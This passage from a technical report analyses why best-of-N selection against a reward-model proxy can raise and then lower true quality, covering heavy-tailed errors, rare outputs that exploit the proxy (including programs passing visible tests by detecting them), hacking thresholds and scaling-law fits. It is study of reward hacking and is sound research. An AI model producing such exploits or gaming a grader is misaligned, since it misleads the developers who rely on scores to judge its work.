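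Their theorem has three conditions besides independence. V must have a finite mean. X must be *subexponential*, which means that a very large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one very large error. The tail of V must also be thinner than that of X by more than a factor of t, so that very good outputs are much rarer than very large errors. Under these conditions, as t rises without limit, the average V of the kept outputs returns to the average over all outputs, so selection achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the tail of X is thinner than exponential, as with normal errors, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the kept outputs grows without limit.

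An output can score very high because it is good or because its error is large, and the more plausible explanation depends on the tail of the error distribution. If errors are normal, an error of six standard deviations is about 245 times less likely than one of five. If extra true quality could account for that last standard deviation, it is the far more plausible explanation, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good output. If errors instead have a heavy tail whose density falls as the cube of the error's size, an error of 51 units is only 6 per cent less likely than one of 50. Assuming an extra unit of true quality then makes the score barely more likely, so an extreme score is hardly evidence of quality.

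Gui and colleagues work out the cases in between for a true objective with an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches the limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off below the limit. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a correct answer adds one unit to the score, and the Laplace error has a scale of 0.5. The odds that a top-scoring answer is correct are then e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the success rate levels off at 88 per cent. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, quality eventually returns to the average of all outputs.

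Quality can be slow to fall back as N grows. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 with t-distributed errors and six different proxy-target correlations. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, where the tails are heaviest, quality rose and then fell at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A higher correlation delayed and weakened the fall without preventing it.

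If error is independent of true quality, best-of-N selection cannot lower expected quality below the average of all outputs, however heavy the error's tails. Raising one output's true quality while holding its error and all the other scores fixed raises its proxy score, so its chance of winning cannot fall. Because error is independent of quality, the probability of winning therefore never decreases as true quality rises. By Robertson's theorem, the expected gain from best-of-N is the covariance between an output's true quality and N times its probability of winning, and this covariance cannot be negative when that probability never decreases with quality.

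Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. A smaller reward model's scores for random text were also approximately normal, but Starling's were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to matter. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the samples are small compared with the space of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also say that error and true quality are probably not independent in practice, in which case true quality is no longer guaranteed to stay at or above average.

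### Noisier scores for worse outputs

Independence fails if a reward model's scores are less consistent for bad outputs than for good ones. Some wrong answers are obviously wrong, but others look excellent, and best-of-N selects those.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the scores in each group are normal, correct answers have the higher mean, and incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. The means decide the contest when N is small, and the standard deviations decide it when N is large. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

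N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues describe N* as a rough scale and not the exact optimum. It is extremely sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. If the means are one unit apart, N* is about 23 for a difference of 0.4, about 260 for a difference of 0.3, and about 270,000 for a difference of 0.2. A developer who estimates these quantities from a few hundred labelled answers could easily be wrong about N* by a factor of ten or more.

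Gui and colleagues prove a more general version in which true quality can take many values. If the error is normal but its spread depends on quality, then as N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the quality level at which the error has the largest spread. If the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, best-of-N eventually selects them. They confirmed this in simulation, and in one of the cases where quality fell, the proxy still ranked about 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

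### Rare outputs that exploit the proxy

The simplest way for quality to fall far below average is for a few bad outputs to receive the highest scores. A model might occasionally write a response that has features the reward model scores highly but doesn't answer the question, or a program that passes the visible tests by detecting them.

Suppose one output in 1,000 is such an exploit. It beats every ordinary output on the proxy and has a true quality of −5 standard deviations. Among all other outputs the baseline holds with ρ = 0.6. The winner is an exploit whenever the batch contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. Otherwise its expected quality is 0.6κ_N. Therefore

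V(N) = 0.999^N × 0.6κ_N − 5 × (1 − 0.999^N)

| N | Probability that an exploit wins | Expected quality if none does | Expected quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.94 | −2.45 |

Expected quality peaks at about 1.05 just below N = 40. Beyond about N = 300, the selected output is worse on average than a single random output.

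Each extra draw has a chance of about one in 1,000 of replacing a good answer with an exploit. This risk lowers the true objective by an average of about 0.006 standard deviations per draw, and that loss hardly changes with N. The expected gain from finding a better ordinary answer shrinks from 0.029 standard deviations per draw at N = 10 to 0.002 at N = 100. The true objective peaks where the gain equals the loss, and falls beyond that point.

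If exploits were a hundred times rarer, at one output in 100,000, the peak would move to about N = 2,300. A developer who tested every N up to 1,000 would see the curve rise throughout. Gui and colleagues show more generally that if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of outputs, their best-of-N curves are almost identical until N approaches 1/δ. Testing a pool of a given size therefore cannot show for certain what happens at larger values of N.

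### Can the curve turn more than once?

The curves so far rise, fall or do one after the other. Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that nothing more complicated can happen. Their theorem covers any selection method with a single dial for its strength, such as N in best-of-N, and makes three assumptions:

- Turning up the dial shifts probability towards higher-scoring outputs throughout the range. For best-of-N, the density at a larger N₂ divided by the density at a smaller N₁ is proportional to u^(N₂−N₁), which rises with u.
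- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the dial also rises with u. For best-of-N this rate is 1/N + log u.
- The true reward is bounded. It must also be non-negative, but adding a constant can always ensure this.

The theorem then implies that the derivative of expected true reward changes sign at most once. With this *single-crossing* property, true reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". In reward hacking, the value of N at the peak is the *hacking threshold*.

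As stated, the theorem is too broad. Let m(u) be 0 for the lowest fifth of outputs, 1 up to the 80th percentile, 0.5 up to the 99th and 1 for the top 1 per cent. This true reward is bounded, but V(N) rises from 0.71 at N = 1 to 0.79 at N = 2, falls to 0.59 at N = 15 and then rises towards 1. The proof uses a theorem about how averaging smooths a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with N. The counterexample and this diagnosis are this report's own.

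Gui and colleagues prove that the curve V(N) has no more turning points than m(u), so best-of-N can remove turning points from the relation between score and quality but cannot add them. If m(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak, and a developer can safely stop at the first N where another draw no longer helps. The single-peak condition is reasonable for one prompt, but it can fail for an average over many. If easy prompts peak at one quantile and hard prompts at another, the averaged m(u) may have two peaks even though each prompt has only one.

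### Finding the threshold

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the threshold, needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles to estimate m(u), then searches numerically for the N at which the estimated derivative of V(N) is zero. In the terms used here, this is where Cov(m(U), log U) crosses zero. The developer does this once and uses the resulting N from then on.

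HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-N*, which picks one of the N outputs at random with a preference for high scores, by adjusting the strength of that preference. To test this, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and defined the true reward to equal the proxy score except at the top, where it fell as the proxy score rose. When the two differed only on the top 5 per cent of responses, tuned soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a second test, they trained small reward models on another reward model's labels. Wherever true reward rose and then fell, an ordinary search over settings could still find a good threshold.

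HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true rewards, and a proxy is used because those are hard to collect for every output. The estimate also depends on rare high-scoring outputs. In the example with one exploit in 1,000 outputs, a calibration sample of 200 has only an 18 per cent chance of containing an exploit. Without one, the estimated m(u) would rise over its whole range, and HedgeTune would return the largest N available.

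Yano and colleagues try to calculate N* without labels by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to a batch of proxy scores and treating the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. The method assumes that the reward model is right on average, and it fails if high scores mostly go to exploits.

A threshold also applies only to the setup that produced it. Gui and colleagues had the reward model Tulu-3 8B score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at N = 64, with no statistically clear decline afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at N = 256. When the researchers hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, accuracy no longer clearly declined, so the drop may have come from the change of format rather than the missing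 question.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model can produce only five outputs, and two proxies score them differently.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
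| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random output has an expected true reward of 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-N raises this to 0.68 at N = 8, because it usually selects output c. At larger N it selects d and then e, and true reward falls towards 0.10. Proxy B overrates the most common output, so true reward falls from N = 2 onwards and approaches zero.

By this report's calculation, the correlation between proxy and true reward over the model's ordinary outputs is −0.43 for proxy B and 0.93 for proxy A. Proxy B's negative correlation is a clear warning sign. But proxy A also makes best-of-N worse than random selection at N = 100, despite its high correlation.

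A correlation weights every output by how often the model produces it, but best-of-N gives the top outputs up to N times that weight. In the rare-exploit example, suppose the exploits score six standard deviations above average on the proxy. Including them lowers the overall correlation only from 0.60 to 0.55, but it lowers expected quality at N = 1,000 by more than four standard deviations. An exploit that is rarer and more harmful can affect the correlation even less and still cause a larger loss once N is large enough for the samples to include it.

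Average measures may still be useful warnings. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. The researchers then chose a limit on N using half the data and checked on the other half whether it helped. A measure of quality among the top-scoring answers predicted this very well, but so did the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and the difference between the two was not statistically clear. The limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 trials, so the comparison rests on few failures. It also doesn't cover exploits too rare to appear among 32 answers.

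### What a correlation can guarantee

A correlation does bound the loss if we also limit how far selection moves the distribution of outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as the original model. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. This is a stricter test than overoptimization. In the rare-exploit example, overoptimization begins just below N = 40, but reward hacking begins only at about N = 300.

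One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do, but it can stop being a reasonable proxy when a learning algorithm finds ways of driving that people never use. The definition allows this because it places almost no constraint on how proxy and true reward differ in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

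Laidlaw and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable penalty from the proxy reward gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty depends on the *χ² divergence*, the variance under the base policy of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the base policy's. The penalty must be larger when the proxy and true rewards are more weakly correlated. It often protected true reward better than the usual KL divergence penalty in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and language-model training.

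Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask instead for the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation, and train against that. Their bound translates directly to best-of-N, where the χ² divergence is (N−1)²/(2N−1). If proxy scores are normal, the gain in the true objective, in standard deviations, is at least

rκ_N − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − κ_N²)

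Robertson's theorem gives a short proof. The gain is the covariance between true quality and relative fitness. Relative fitness is the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, here Nu^(N−1). True quality is r times the proxy score plus a remainder uncorrelated with that score. The first part contributes rκ_N, as in the baseline. The remainder has standard deviation √(1 − r²), and the part of fitness uncorrelated with the proxy score has variance χ² − κ_N². A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in magnitude, so the remainder can lower the gain by at most the second term. This proof and the figures below are this report's own.

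For r = 0.6, the largest gain the bound guarantees is 0.28, at N = 3. Beyond N = 7 it guarantees no gain, and at N = 100 it permits a loss of 3.7 standard deviations. To guarantee any gain, r must exceed 0.67 at N = 10, 0.93 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 1,000. The required r rises because the χ² divergence grows roughly as N/2, from 49 at N = 100 to 499 at N = 1,000, while the KL divergence grows only as log N.

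Liu and colleagues derive the exact worst case for a given correlation, so the correlation alone cannot support a better guarantee. In the worst case for best-of-N at large N, the true objective rises with the proxy over most of the range and falls sharply in roughly the top 1/N of scores, much as it does when rare exploits win. A developer who wants to use best-of-100 with an ordinary reward model therefore needs evidence about the winning outputs, such as human ratings of a few hundred winners at N = 100.

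## Do measured reward curves fit the theory?

The Gaussian baseline predicts that the true objective rises in a nearly straight line when plotted against √KL. Measured curves usually rise at first, but they bend downwards as N grows, and many eventually fall. The correlation between proxy score and true objective roughly predicts the early gain if it is measured within prompts, but it is little help in predicting where the fall begins.

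### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues ran what is still the reference experiment. They had a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters answer ordinary written instructions. A gold model with 6 billion parameters then labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Finally, they ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the winners' average gold scores.

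Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between proxies. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the form predicted the new gold scores well. Since they had fixed the formula beforehand, this is better evidence than a close fit to existing data.

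In breeders' terms, α is the straight line. The baseline gives a gain of about 1.3ρd standard deviations, so α should be about 1.3ρ times the standard deviation of gold scores among answers to one prompt. The β term is what the baseline lacks. If β is zero, the gold score rises for ever. (This reading, and the calculations in the next subsection, are this report's own.)

### Where the curve peaks

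The slope of R(d) is α − 2βd, which is the marginal return on a little more d. It starts at α and falls steadily, reaching zero at

d = α/2β

where the gain is α²/4β. The straight line alone would give α²/2β at that point, so at the peak the β term has always cancelled exactly half of the baseline's gain.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to N of about 1,400.

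| N | d | Gain in gold score | Marginal return, α − 2βd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.27 |

Because α is 1, the second column is also the gain that the baseline would predict.

The curve is very flat near its peak. Best-of-100 achieves 94 per cent of the maximum gain with a fourteenth of the draws needed to reach the peak. The flatness also makes the best N hard to estimate. If α were 0.9 instead of 1, the peak would move to about N = 430, and if α were 1.1, to about 5,200. But a developer who used N = 430 when the true peak was at 1,400 would lose only 1 per cent of the gain.

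The gain in this example also falls slowly, returning to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws. In the previous section's rare-exploit example, by contrast, the selected output was worse than a random one beyond about N = 300.

A gentle bend in the relation between proxy score and quality produces nearly this form. In the previous section's example of answers that improve with detail until they become bloated, average quality fell below the straight line in proportion to s² − 1, where s is the proxy score in standard deviations. Among best-of-N winners, the average of s² − 1 is about 1.2 times the KL divergence at N = 10, 1.5 times at N = 100 and 1.7 times at N = 60,000. Since the KL divergence is d², such a bend lowers average quality by an amount roughly proportional to d², as the β term does.

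But a smooth average does not rule out exploits. Suppose 5 per cent of prompts have an exploit that occurs once in 10 to 100 outputs, another 5 per cent have one that occurs once in 100 to 1,000, and so on, and that each exploit is 5 standard deviations worse than the answer it displaces. With every tenfold increase in N, exploits are then selected on roughly another 5 per cent of prompts, which lowers the average by 0.25. Because KL divergence rises by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase, this looks like a β of 0.11. The average curve would be nearly the same as if every answer had become slightly worse, although most prompts would be unaffected and a few would get terrible answers. Distinguishing the two cases requires results for individual prompts.

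### What Gao and colleagues made of α and β

Gao and colleagues attributed the two constants to different kinds of Goodhart effect. They interpreted the gap between the proxy score's slope and α as the regressional effect, the shortfall that their truth-plus-noise equation predicts. They expected β to come mostly from the extremal effect, because selection moves outputs away from those the proxy was trained on, and its scores track quality less well on unfamiliar outputs. For best-of-N, β decreased smoothly as the proxy got larger, which they took as a sign that larger reward models are more robust.

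This attribution is reasonable, but two things complicate it. First, the gap in slopes depends on how the proxy is scaled. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's confidence on a set of test pairs. This rescaling shrinks a noisy proxy's scores, which removes part of the regressional gap before it can be measured.

The other complication is that β can be positive even when the proxy is perfect. If very good answers are rarer than a normal distribution implies, selecting on the gold score would give a curve that bends downwards but never falls. The proxy scores provide some evidence of this. Under the baseline they should follow a nearly straight line that bends very slightly upwards, but they bent slightly downwards, mostly at low KL divergence, and then grew roughly in a straight line. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.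 When they fitted the gold-score formula to them, β was much smaller than for the gold scores, so most of the bend in the gold curve must have another cause.

Gao and colleagues compared answer-writing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but surprisingly, both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

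One possible reason is that the larger model's answers to a prompt vary less in quality, which should shrink α and β by the same factor. The peak at α/2β would then stay in the same place but be lower. But the gap between proxy and gold scores should also shrink, and Gao and colleagues found that it was almost the same for both models. Two model sizes are too few to settle the question.

### Reinforcement learning

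Gao and colleagues also trained the answering model against each proxy by reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, but a different formula fitted it better:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues point out that its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training. A single value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β varied between them.

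Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Training can change a model in many ways that affect neither score, such as its choice between two equivalent phrasings, and all of them add to the KL divergence. The same KL divergence therefore represents much less selection on the proxy under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N.

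A breeder would instead measure selection by the selection differential, the gain in the proxy score. On that scale the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to limit overoptimization during training. In this experiment, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

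### How much does more preference data help?

The experiment also varied the number of labelled pairs used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same pairs did not help, while four times as many pairs helped considerably. More data gave better gold scores, but α and β did not follow a clean trend.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a trend directly in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons drawn from up to 1,000 prompts. To test each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the N that gave the highest average gold score. The gain at that N was nearly linear in √log M, where M is the number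 of training comparisons.

They had derived this form from a simple model. Imagine a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable as answers. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and must choose a suitable response without moving more than K nats from the original distribution. Two limits then apply to the expected gain:

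- A shift of K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K), the limit from Mroueh's work.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the others, so each of them is average in expectation. The best possible outcome is therefore to pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of that many draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

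The gain can't exceed the smaller limit, so, ignoring constants, it grows no faster than √min(K, log M). A developer can get close to this ceiling. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The gain from choosing the best suitable one grows at the same rate as the ceiling, because log √M is half of log M. For large M and K, this gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The result also holds when the comparisons are noisy, since each response's share of wins still gives nearly the right ranking if there are enough comparisons.

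The arithmetic is the same as for best-of-N, because both limits come from choosing among normal draws. The KL budget limits how many draws a developer can effectively choose from, and the amount of data limits how many the developer can tell apart. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-N, whose KL divergence is close to log N − 1, this means that N should grow in proportion to M. Extra data helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

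### How strong is the evidence for √log M?

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The data show that gains grow very slowly with M, but not whether they grow as log M or √log M.

This experiment could hardly have distinguished a curve in log M from one in √log M for a single proxy, because the two are almost the same over this range. By this report's calculation, a straight line in log M explains 99.8 per cent of the variation in √log M at ten points spaced as in the experiment. Even with a thousand times more data, the curves would not differ dramatically. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the total improvement over M = 600 would be 2.11 times as large at 300 million comparisons as at 300,000 under the log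 M curve, and 1.85 times as large under the √log M curve.

Across the other settings, √log M fitted slightly better overall. Aouad and colleagues compared it with log M prompt by prompt and found that it fitted clearly better for both larger proxies when the labels were noiseless. They found no clear difference for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The noise reversed about a third of the labels, but √log M still explained about 95 per cent of the variation.

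The experiment supports the shape of the law more than the mechanism behind it. In the model, a comparison gives no information about responses other than those compared. But the test prompts were all new, so every gain came from the proxies' ability to generalize, which the model represents by the single number p. The fitted line also has a free intercept, which the theoretical formula does not. The theory limits the gain but doesn't explain why it would fall. If a developer used the comparisons as well as possible, the gold reward would level off as K grew, as it would under the baseline with a limited supply of candidates.

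Aouad and colleagues also checked whether gold scores within a prompt are normally distributed. They picked four prompts without looking at the scores and plotted all 8,192 scores for each. All four were skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a normal distribution has zero). The most skewed distribution, from a prompt about ideas for motivational stories, also had heavier tails overall than a normal distribution.

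Negative skew means that terrible answers are more common than excellent ones. The upper tail is usually thinner too, so at large N even a perfect scorer would gain less than κ_N standard deviations from best-of-N. This would bend the gold curve downwards even if the proxy had no error, as suggested above for Gao and colleagues' proxy scores. Four prompts are too few to show how common the pattern is.

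### Does the correlation predict the slope?

Few researchers have directly tested the baseline's prediction that best-of-N achieves a fraction ρ of the gain a perfect scorer would give.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Quality labels supplied with the data served as the gold standard. GPT-5's scores correlated with these labels at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved 21 per cent of the possible gain.

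The baseline predicts 27 per cent from the within-prompt correlation and 47 per cent from the overall one. The within-prompt figure is much closer to the measured result, though still too high. Coarse scores probably explain part of the difference, because they weaken selection. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time.

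The overall correlation of 0.47 arose mostly because the judge's scores tracked which prompts tend to get good answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the labels. By this report's calculation, agreement within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the correlation.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give a more general reason to measure the correlation within prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks. Reward models are usually trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so training leaves these constants undetermined. These constants can raise or lower the overall correlation without affecting selection.

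In their experiments, they used six reward models to select the highest-scoring 30 per cent of answers from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score did not change how answers to the same prompt were ranked, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0 to 4 scale. A developer filtering training data across prompts therefore needs a different measure from one using best-of-N.

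Within-prompt correlations in published experiments are lower than the 0.6 used in many of the examples above. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, report several within-prompt rank correlations for instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. Rank correlations of this size are close to ordinary ones.

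| Proxy | Gold standard | Correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 1,000 training examples | Pythia-2.8B, 9,600 examples | 0.19 |
| Pythia-1B, 2,000 training examples | Pythia-2.8B, 9,600 examples | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1B, 4,000 training examples | Pythia-2.8B, 9,600 examples | 0.36 |
| SHP-Large | Eurus | 0.32 |
| SHP-XL | Eurus | 0.39 |
| OASST | Eurus | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 judge (Landesberg) | Supplied quality labels | 0.27 |

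All seven average correlations are positive, so the baseline predicts that more draws always help. But with the Pythia proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. When training data were limited, it fell beyond N = 32. The averages may hide large differences between prompts. For the weakest proxy, Jinnai and colleagues report an average of 0.19 with a spread of 0.26. If this spread is the standard deviation between prompts, the correlation was negative for roughly a quarter of them, and selection would do harm on those prompts from the second draw.

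The correlation between proxy and gold standard was a better guide to how far the proxy could be trusted. Jinnai and colleagues tested a version of best-of-N that discourages the selection of unusual answers by adding a bonus for resembling the other answers to the same prompt. The best bonus was close to zero when the proxy and gold standard correlated at 0.66. A large bonus worked best when the same proxy was tested against gold standards that correlated with it at only 0.20 and 0.29.

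### Accuracy as a substitute for correlation

Developers more often report a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what accuracy implies if the proxy is the truth plus normal noise, and solved the resulting equation numerically. A standard result about normal distributions gives the answer directly:

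ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − ½))

A pairwise accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a ρ of 0.31, 70 per cent to 0.59 and 80 per cent to 0.81. Each pair must be two answers to the same prompt, and ties make the conversion inaccurate. Landesberg's judge was right on 67.6 per cent of the pairs where neither the judge nor the labels tied, which would imply a ρ of 0.53, twice the measured value.

Wen and colleagues tested the prediction with ten reward models, all trained from the same language model but with different shares of their training labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They ran these with N up to 1,280 on 2,733 prompts.

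With more accurate proxies, best-of-N generally achieved a larger share of the possible gain (correlation 0.75). Under the baseline, this share equals ρ. But some combinations were far from the predicted curve, and proxies with similar accuracy could behave quite differently. Replacing accuracy with the average within-prompt correlation hardly helped. When both were measured on five answers per prompt, each had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the share of the gain achieved.

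Developers can still use a correlation to rank proxies that differ widely in quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their best-of-16 results on several practical tasks and found a correlation of 0.87. This supports using such a benchmark to choose between reward models at small N, but it doesn't show how large N can safely be.

How much a proxy's own score rises doesn't help in choosing a proxy. Under the baseline, best-of-N raises every proxy's score by κ_N of its own standard deviations, whether or not the proxy tracks quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ran best-of-N with three proxies, up to N = 405 on 1,000 prompts. The conventionally trained reward model gave the outputs it selected the highest normalized scores of the three, but the gold model scored those outputs lowest.

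### What a gold model cannot show

Wen and colleagues' results also depended on which reward model was the gold standard. Gold scores hardly fell as N grew when the gold standard was the model trained on unaltered labels, but they fell noticeably for almost every proxy when it was a model trained with 15 per cent of its labels reversed. The proxies came from the same ten models in both cases. The same proxy can therefore have a different β when it is measured against a different gold standard.

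A gold model may also share errors with the proxy, since both are neural networks trained on similar data. In an invented example, suppose human judgement of quality has a variance of 1, and the gold score adds an independent bias towards confident prose, also with a variance of 1. The proxy has learned both parts and adds independent noise with a variance of 1. It then correlates at 0.82 with the gold score but only at 0.58 with human judgement. At N = 100, the gold score would rise by 2.05 standard deviations and human judgement by 1.45, each measured in its own standard deviations. But if very confident prose started to annoy people, their judgement could fall while the gold score continued to rise.

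Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are likely to be correlated. They also acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that their experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the labels it learns from, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Labellers sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Gold-model experiments can't detect this because they define the gold score as the truth.

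They also did not expect their small GPT-3 models to be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may fail for models that can. A deliberate exploit need not become rarer the way lucky errors do, so a curve fitted to weaker models might not predict it.

The rise and fall also appears without a gold model, so it is not an artefact of using one. Yu and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and found that best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. Correct answers are an objective standard that shares no biases with the reward model. Most chatbot requests have no such standard, so a developer who wants to know where helpfulness peaks must have people rate the selected outputs at several values of N.

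## What does a second or third filter add?

Developers often pass a batch of outputs through several filters. If every filter uses the same fixed score, the later ones do nothing that a single stricter filter wouldn't do. A filter that uses a different score can add a lot, depending mainly on whether its errors differ from those of the first. All of this applies to one fixed batch. Rounds that generate new outputs between filters work differently, because they renew the variation that selection uses up. (Numerical examples without a named source, and the parallels drawn between breeding methods and reward models, are this report's own.)

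### The same score twice

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a prompt. A developer splits them into ten groups of ten, keeps the highest-scoring answer in each group, and then picks the highest-scoring of the ten winners. That answer has the highest score of all 100, so the procedure is the same as best-of-100, with a selection intensity of 2.51. Adding the intensities of two best-of-10 selections would overstate this as 3.08, an intensity that takes about 570 draws to reach.

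The sum is too high because the ten winners' scores vary less than those of ten random answers. Their standard deviation is 0.59, compared with 1 for the whole batch, so the second selection adds only 0.97 to the intensity, compared with 1.54 for the first.

Keeping the top tenth of a large batch and then the top tenth of the survivors is the same as keeping the top hundredth of the batch. The first cut has a selection intensity of 1.75, and the second adds only 0.91.

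Scoring the survivors again helps only if the new score has fresh noise, as a test with new questions does, in which case it counts as a second score.

### What the first cut does to the survivors

A first cut also weakens the correlation between the score and the true objective among the outputs that remain. To see by how much, measure both in standard deviations and write the true objective as ρs + e. Here s is the proxy score and e is the part of true quality that the score cannot predict, which has variance 1 − ρ². Let x be the cut-off and i the selection intensity, and define

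k = i(i − x)

For a normally distributed score, the variance among survivors is 1 − k, a standard result that appears in a review of breeding theory by Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2022), *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*. The cut looks only at s, so it leaves e alone. Among the survivors, then:

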